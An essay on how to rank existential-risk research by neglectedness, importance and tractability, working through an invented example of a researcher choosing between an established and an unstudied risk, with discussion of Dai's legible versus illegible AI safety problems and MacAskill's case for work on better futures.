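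A researcher with 20 working years ahead of her is choosing between two risks. The established risk has a 5 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next 20 years, and 1,000 people work on it. The unstudied risk is an idea she came across in her reading. She thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is real and that, if it is, it is as dangerous as the established one. That makes it a tenth as important. Nobody works on it full-time, though the spare hours of a few enthusiasts add up to about one worker. (All these figures are invented.)

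At first she treats the two risks as equally tractable. The unstudied risk has a tenth of the importance and a thousandth of the workers, so by the usual formula a year of her work would do 100 times as much good there.

### Is effort really scarce?

The three factors multiply to expected value only if people define them in an idealised way, as Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, points out, and that probably isn't how most people use them. Oesterheld compares three definitions of neglectedness:

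- If more resources went to the cause, people could carry out more promising projects.
- The person choosing cares about the cause much more than the rest of society does.
- Few people or dollars go to the problem now.

The researcher wants to know whether extra work on a problem would be valuable. People mostly look at how many people work on it and how much money is spent, because these are easier to measure, but they matter only as rough guides to the value of extra work. Estimating that value from a headcount requires a curve of diminishing returns, and these curves differ between problems in scale as well as shape. For example, a million dollars a year might nearly finish a small problem but barely begin a large one.

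Oesterheld also warns against counting the same consideration twice. If a researcher rates a crowded problem as less tractable because other people have already done the easy tasks, and then divides by the number of people working on it, she has penalised it twice for being crowded.

The next step is to look for work that goes by another name. In the example, she finds nine people in neighbouring fields whose research bears on the unstudied risk, although none of them has the danger in mind. The count rises from one worker to ten, and her advantage falls from 100 to 10. Nine extra people would barely change the count for the established risk. Small headcounts therefore need the most careful checking, although people have usually checked them least.

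A researcher can also look for neglected work within a crowded problem. Governments and foundations spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war, but very little on how to feed people if smoke from a war blocked out the sun. Suppose 1,000 people work on a risk, and only 50 of them work on a source that accounts for a fifth of the danger. That source has a fifth of the importance but a twentieth of the workers, so an extra year of work on it does four times as much good as an average year of work on the whole risk.

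Someone ranking existential-risk research should also count whichever resource is scarce. Feng notes that money can move between causes quickly, while skilled people differ from one another and take years to train. A field can therefore have plenty of money and still be badly short of researchers. A field can also have little money because nobody has found a project that would work on a larger scale, in which case more staff may not help either.

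### Why is no one working on it?

Most causes of neglect keep people away from trivial and serious problems alike. If one of these causes fully explains why no one is working on a problem, the neglect is almost no evidence about the problem's importance.

| Why no one works on it | How far to lower belief in its importance | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Other people don't share the researcher's values | Hardly at all, if her values are sound | Find people who do share them, and see whether they support the work |
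| The benefits go to everyone, or to future people | Hardly at all | Ask whether anyone could sell a solution or win votes with one |
| The problem is obscure | Hardly at all if few competent people have come across it, but more if many have | Ask specialists, separately, whether they have heard of it |
| The work is bad for careers | Hardly at all, unless people with secure jobs avoid it too | Ask junior researchers what they would risk, and look at what senior and retired ones do |
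| Competent people examined it and rejected it | A great deal | Find them, get their reasons and test those reasons |
| It looks hopeless | Very little, but lower the estimate of tractability | Find out what people tried, when they tried it and what has changed since |

The first row needs care because the people who stay away may share more of her values than she thinks. As in sbehmer's model, the more they share, the more their absence should worry her. The last row also carries a risk of double counting. If people gave up because the problem was too hard, she should lower her estimate of its tractability but not of its importance.

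The thread *Resources for finding neglected scientific problems* warns that neglect is often a trap, but it also lists signs that people are avoiding a problem for reasons unrelated to its impact. The work may be boring or low in status, or take a long time to pay off. A solution might cost established companies money, as a one-shot vaccine with the same effect as a weight-loss drug would cost the drug's makers. Or the problem may affect only the powerless, such as animals and people in extreme poverty. These signs are useful, but they only remove a reason to doubt that the problem is worth working on, since plenty of boring, low-status work isn't worth doing.

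Someone who likes an idea may be tempted to settle on an explanation for its neglect that doesn't count against it. One protection is to write down, before asking specialists, what they would say if the explanation were right. If the problem is obscure, most of them won't have heard of it, and some will want to know more. If several say that their field already worked through it in the 1990s, obscurity isn't the cause, and the next step is to ask for the papers.

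Usually she will be unsure whether anybody has looked. Let *e* be the chance that a competent group examined the problem. If no group did, nobody works on it whether or not it is important. If one did, assume that it rejects 90 per cent of unimportant problems and, by mistake, 20 per cent of important ones, and that somebody starts work on any problem it doesn't reject. The likelihood ratio for finding no workers is then

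$$\frac{P(N \mid I)}{P(N \mid U)} = \frac{1-0.8e}{1-0.1e}$$

| Chance that a competent group examined it | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the risk is real, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.63 | 6.6% |
| 90% | 0.31 | 3.3% |
| 100% | 0.22 | 2.4% |

How much she should discount an unstudied risk because no one else is working on it depends on whether somebody competent looked at it and dropped it, which she can investigate by asking around. In the example, she thinks there is an even chance that somebody did. Her probability that the risk is real therefore falls from 10 to 6.6 per cent, and her advantage falls from 10 to 6.6.

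### Will others take it up?

The cause of neglect also helps predict how long it will last. In *Neglectedness is not enough*, Matta lists people far away, people in the distant future and non-human beings as consistently neglected, along with small or uncertain risks and long shots. Caring about the first three takes unusually broad empathy, while dealing sensibly with risks and long shots takes careful reasoning. Matta expects neglect that comes from poor reasoning to end sooner, because people have selfish reasons to correct it. His examples are climate change and AI, which attracted more resources as the threats became more real and noticeable.

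The reason people neglect a problem affects what kind of work to do on it. If they don't care about it, the problem may always need a few dedicated workers. But a problem they haven't thought about may only need help getting started, in which case advocacy or an early donation could achieve more than a career of direct work.

Dai, in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), goes further and argues that work on some problems is harmful because decision-makers, such as company leaders and government officials, can readily see and understand them. He calls such problems legible. One example is an AI system that helps people build biological weapons on request. Illegible problems are obscure to decision-makers because they are hard to understand or in a common blind spot.

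Dai assumes that leaders are unlikely to deploy a powerful AI system while they can see an unsolved problem with it. If so, solving a legible problem, meaning one that leaders can see, brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the problems they can't see, so it does little good and may do harm. Making an illegible problem legible avoids this, and Dai thinks it is almost as good as solving the problem, because leaders will then wait for a solution. He also ranks it above trying to solve the problem directly, since companies probably won't adopt a solution to a problem they don't recognise.

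On this view, work on a problem can go from beneficial to harmful while someone is doing it. Once a researcher has made her problem legible, she should move to one that is still illegible, if any remain, instead of staying to solve the first, though few people or organisations would find that easy.

Dai reports a counterargument from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, that some illegible problems can't be solved until certain legible ones are. To align AI systems far more capable than today's, researchers may first have to learn to align current models, for instance by training them on people's ratings of their answers. Dai would question the details and ask whether even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. Christiano's point still holds wherever the legible work is a prerequisite.

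Several commenters disputed Dai's assumption that leaders will wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the company's chatbot notoriously praised Hitler. Another thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to slow down just because the document describing its models' intended behaviour was poor. If so, improving that document would make the models safer without making them arrive sooner.

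Whether solving a legible problem early does good or harm depends on whether leaders would have waited for the solution before deploying. Suppose someone's work solves such a problem a year early. If leaders would have waited, deployment comes a year sooner, and losing that year raises the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. If they would have deployed anyway, the work lowers the chance by 2 points. On balance, the work does harm only if the probability that leaders would have waited is above about 29 per cent. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies endorsed a slowdown, which makes Dai's assumption that leaders would wait a little easier to believe than when he wrote. But endorsing a slowdown is much easier than delaying a product.

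Another commenter argued that the best time to work on a danger may be when it is most legible. Just before AI becomes dangerous, researchers will be able to demonstrate the problems and test solutions in real systems. The objection is fair because Dai compared equally tractable problems, and legible problems will often be easier to work on.

Dai thought it remarkable that nobody had written down such a simple argument in two or three decades. A commenter found much the same logic in a 2023 talk by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. In Dai's terms, Shlegeris looks for problems that AI companies can't see now but will see when they are about to deploy transformative AI, so that the research is ready when they want it. The commenter concluded that both sides already favour neglected problems and disagree mainly about which ones will become obvious without help. Dai is pessimistic about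 philosophical problems in particular.

For a ranking, this means asking what would make a problem easy for others to recognize, and when. The researcher in the example thinks there is an even chance that a harmless but obvious event will draw attention to the unstudied risk ten years from now, and that 500 people will then work on it for the remaining ten years.

| | Worker-years by the end of the 20 years |
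|---|---|
| Established risk (5,000 so far, then 1,000 people for 20 years) | 25,000 |
| Unstudied risk, if no one joins | 200 |
| Unstudied risk, if 500 people join halfway | 5,200 |

With logarithmic returns, she has to average 1/*r* over the two possible totals, which gives the same result as a certain total of 385 worker-years. The established risk will get 65 times that total. Since the unstudied risk is now 6.6 per cent as important, her advantage there is 65 × 0.066, or 4.3.

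### How intractable could it be?

She has assumed so far that the unstudied risk is as tractable as the established one, although nobody has tried to reduce it. MacAskill defended a similar assumption at the symposium that Tremlett hosted. He was discussing how to make the future better if humanity survives, a cause that he expects to stay extraordinarily neglected because there is so little latent demand for it. He thought this counted for more than any doubts about tractability, and gave four reasons:

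- Tractability generally varies less between problems than importance and neglectedness do.
- People know so little about an unexplored area that they should leave a significant chance that it is fairly tractable.
- The cause has many separate parts, which are unlikely all to be hopeless.
- Some areas that once looked hopeless became tractable, including AI takeover and engineered pathogens.

The second reason is stronger than it may sound. If an area has a 20 per cent chance of being as tractable as a typical one, and is otherwise only a hundredth as tractable, its expected tractability is about 21 per cent of the typical level. An estimate near 1 per cent would require being almost certain that the area was hopeless, and it is hard to be that sure about something nobody has tried. The third reason is similar. If each of five parts independently has a 20 per cent chance of being tractable,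 there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one is.

MacAskill said the fourth reason moved him most, but it is probably the weakest. He picked two areas that turned out well. To know how often unpromising areas turn out well, we would need a list of the ones people entered, including those they left without results.

*Beyond Existential Risk*, a 2026 article from Forethought, describes what work on better futures might involve. It argues that people may soon settle some questions more or less permanently, such as what legal rights digital beings have and who owns resources in space. People could delay these decisions by temporarily banning claims to space resources or by requiring governments to renew major treaties at intervals. They could also try to improve the decisions, for example by keeping any one country or company from dominating the institutions that govern advanced AI.

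The case for this work depends on its scale. *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* gives an example in which humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and a future in which it survives is worth 10 per cent of the best one possible. Removing all risk to survival adds 0.2 × 10, or 2 per cent of the best possible value. Making the future ideal whenever humanity survives adds 0.8 × 90, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. Raising the value of futures in which humanity survives from 10 to 12.5 per cent would be as good as guaranteeing survival. But the 2 and 72 per cent gains assume that each problem is solved completely, and the summary reports that MacAskill considers doubts about tractability the strongest argument against his view.

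David Manheim (2025), in *...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, argues that work to improve the long-term future is much less tractable than reducing existential risk, because that future is so complex, there is little evidence about what would change it, and reliably good measures are hard to find. At the symposium, Mogensen also doubted MacAskill's answer to the worry that the effects of such work would fade. His gut reaction was that extinction this century is at least as likely as an event that locks values in.

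Another participant, Tyler John, questioned whether the area is neglected. In deliberately oversimplified terms, he described attempts to change the long-term future as power grabs by people with particular values. He argued that all powerful people are trying to gain power, so anyone who wants to redistribute it will meet plenty of opposition, even if few others call their work longtermist. But hardly anyone is competing for control of the distant future, so he favoured changes that wouldn't shift power until later.

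Opponents like these belong in the estimate of tractability rather than the count of people working on the problem. A project's support is also hard to predict from its label. David Moss, another commenter, suggested that promoting democracy might appeal to more people than reducing risks from AI, though he added that his group's early research didn't support this.

In the example, the researcher thinks the unstudied risk is equally likely to be as tractable as the established one or only a hundredth as tractable. This halves her advantage, from 4.3 to 2.1. If she were sure that nobody else would ever join, as MacAskill expects for much of the work on better futures, her advantage would be 4.1.

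### Which number reverses the ranking?

A year of work on the unstudied risk now looks about twice as valuable as a year on the established one, down from 100 times at the start. The table shows how much each number would have to change, with the others fixed, for work on the established risk to be more valuable.

| Number | Value in the example | The established risk is ahead if it is |
|---|---|---|
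| Chance that the unstudied risk is real, before any discount for silence | 10% | Below 4.7% |
| Chance that a competent group has already examined it | 50% | Above 93% |
| People working on it today | 10 | Above 22 |
| Chance that 500 people join halfway | 50% | Above 79% |
| Chance that it is as tractable as the established risk | 50% | Below 23% |
| Rate of diminishing returns (η) | 1 | Below 0.84 |

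She could learn for certain that a competent group had looked at the idea and rejected it, which would make the established risk the slightly better choice. There could also be a dozen more people in neighbouring fields, which would almost be enough to reverse the ranking.

But the rate of diminishing returns needs the smallest change, and is probably the number people think about least. Open Philanthropy, which used 0.375 for GiveWell, tends to treat returns to grants as logarithmic by default, according to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*. With square-root returns, a year on the established risk would do 4.5 times as much good as one on the unstudied risk, and at 0.375 it would do 7.6 times as much. Cotton-Barratt's case for logarithmic returns is about fields in their central, productive range. The established risk may well be in that range, but a field of ten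 people may not have reached it, so the estimate for the unstudied risk depends on the logarithmic curve where there is least reason to trust it.

The neglected part of the established risk is the best of the three options with logarithmic returns and close to the best with square-root returns. With logarithmic returns, a year there is worth 4 average years on the established risk, compared with 2.1 for a year on the unstudied risk. With square-root returns, it is worth 0.9, compared with 0.2. It also offers colleagues, funders and a settled case for its importance, although she should still ask why only 50 people work on it.

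### A few months before a career

Since so much depends on numbers the researcher doesn't know, she may do better to spend some time finding them out. Suppose she spends six months investigating whether the unstudied risk is real, then gives the remaining 19.5 years to whichever risk looks better. The table gives the results in average years of work on the established risk. The fallible study wrongly judges 10 per cent of the risks that aren't real to be real, and wrongly dismisses 20 per cent of those that are.

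| | Whole career on the unstudied risk | Whole career on the established risk | Fallible study first | Conclusive study first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic returns | 43 | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| Square-root returns | 4.4 | 20 | 20.1 | 22.5 |

With square-root returns, a career on the unstudied risk would be a bad mistake, but a conclusive half-year study of it would still do more good than spending that time on the established risk, and a fallible study would do about as much. The study is worthwhile because the researcher will probably find nothing and return to the established risk after only half a year. If she publishes her reasons, the next person with the same idea won't need to repeat the study.

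Other writers reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. In *Against neglectedness*, Arepo says that even a shallow investigation gives much better evidence than the heuristic does. A commenter on *Everything is neglected* would use neglectedness only as a first filter, to help organisations that compare causes decide where to start their research. *Best problems to work on*, an older ranking, puts AI third among existential risks for humanity as a whole, but says it might be first for research groups that could do something about its neglect while people work out how much priority it deserves.

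In an interview quoted in the comments on *A cause can be too neglected*, MacAskill gave a further reason to investigate several causes but commit to few. He thought returns follow an S-curve, rising at first while people work out what they can usefully do. When he said that war between great powers was important, people asked what anyone could do about it, and he often didn't know. He took this as a sign that the cause was still at the bottom of the curve. He wanted people to do significant research into other possible top causes and then choose the next one to focus on, instead of splitting their effort among many. The same comments quote Oesterheld's guess that in most causes, the first $10,000 probably goes on setting priorities, organising, or projects that later turn out to be poor choices.

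She should also investigate the unstudied risk before she recruits people to work on it. Suppose she persuaded 500 people to stop working on the established risk and spend the last ten years on the unstudied one. With logarithmic returns and her present estimates, the loss on the established risk would be about twice the gain on the unstudied one. If she had first shown that the unstudied risk was real, the gain would be about seven times the loss. Dai's advice to make obscure problems legible therefore applies only once there is good reason to think they are real.

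The same caution applies to the people who look for neglected problems, because they aren't a random sample. Fringe topics are often more interesting than established ones, especially to people who enjoy disagreeing with the majority, and it is flattering to think you noticed what everyone else missed. Matta suspects that effective altruism's emphasis on neglectedness has less to do with impact than with group psychology, since unusual causes help hold a small movement together. The commenter on *Everything is neglected* worries that this emphasis encourages people to reject established learning. He points out that GiveWell could achieve so much only because other people had already researched global health thoroughly.

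Working on something obscure also requires an unusual temperament. Matta notes that a person can respectably spend a lifetime failing to solve climate change, but gets much less sympathy for failing at a problem that few people think matters. People who don't mind this have an advantage on such problems, while those who only believe they shouldn't mind would do better elsewhere. Most people who want to help may also be unable to contribute to small, strange causes. MacAskill said he couldn't contribute to work on biological risks.

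One safeguard is to decide in advance what would count as failure. Dai's *Problems I've tried to legibilize* lists obscure AI problems he has tried to publicise. In the comments, a reader proposed keeping a public log of how long people search for a clear story of how each problem could lead to catastrophe. The longer they search without finding one, the less likely the problem is to cause a catastrophe. The reader, who had only skimmed the list, saw few problems on it that had gone from obscure to compelling.

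Suppose that each month of searching has a 10 per cent chance of producing a convincing story if the danger is real, and no chance if it isn't. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real, and finds nothing in a year, should lower that to about 3 per cent. The log would be less informative for dangers that are real but hard to describe, which are the ones that concern Dai most. For those, a month of searching might have only a 2 per cent chance of success, and a year without success would lower the probability to just 8 per cent. A researcher should therefore estimate the monthly chance before she starts, so that a wish to justify a wasted year doesn't influence her estimate.
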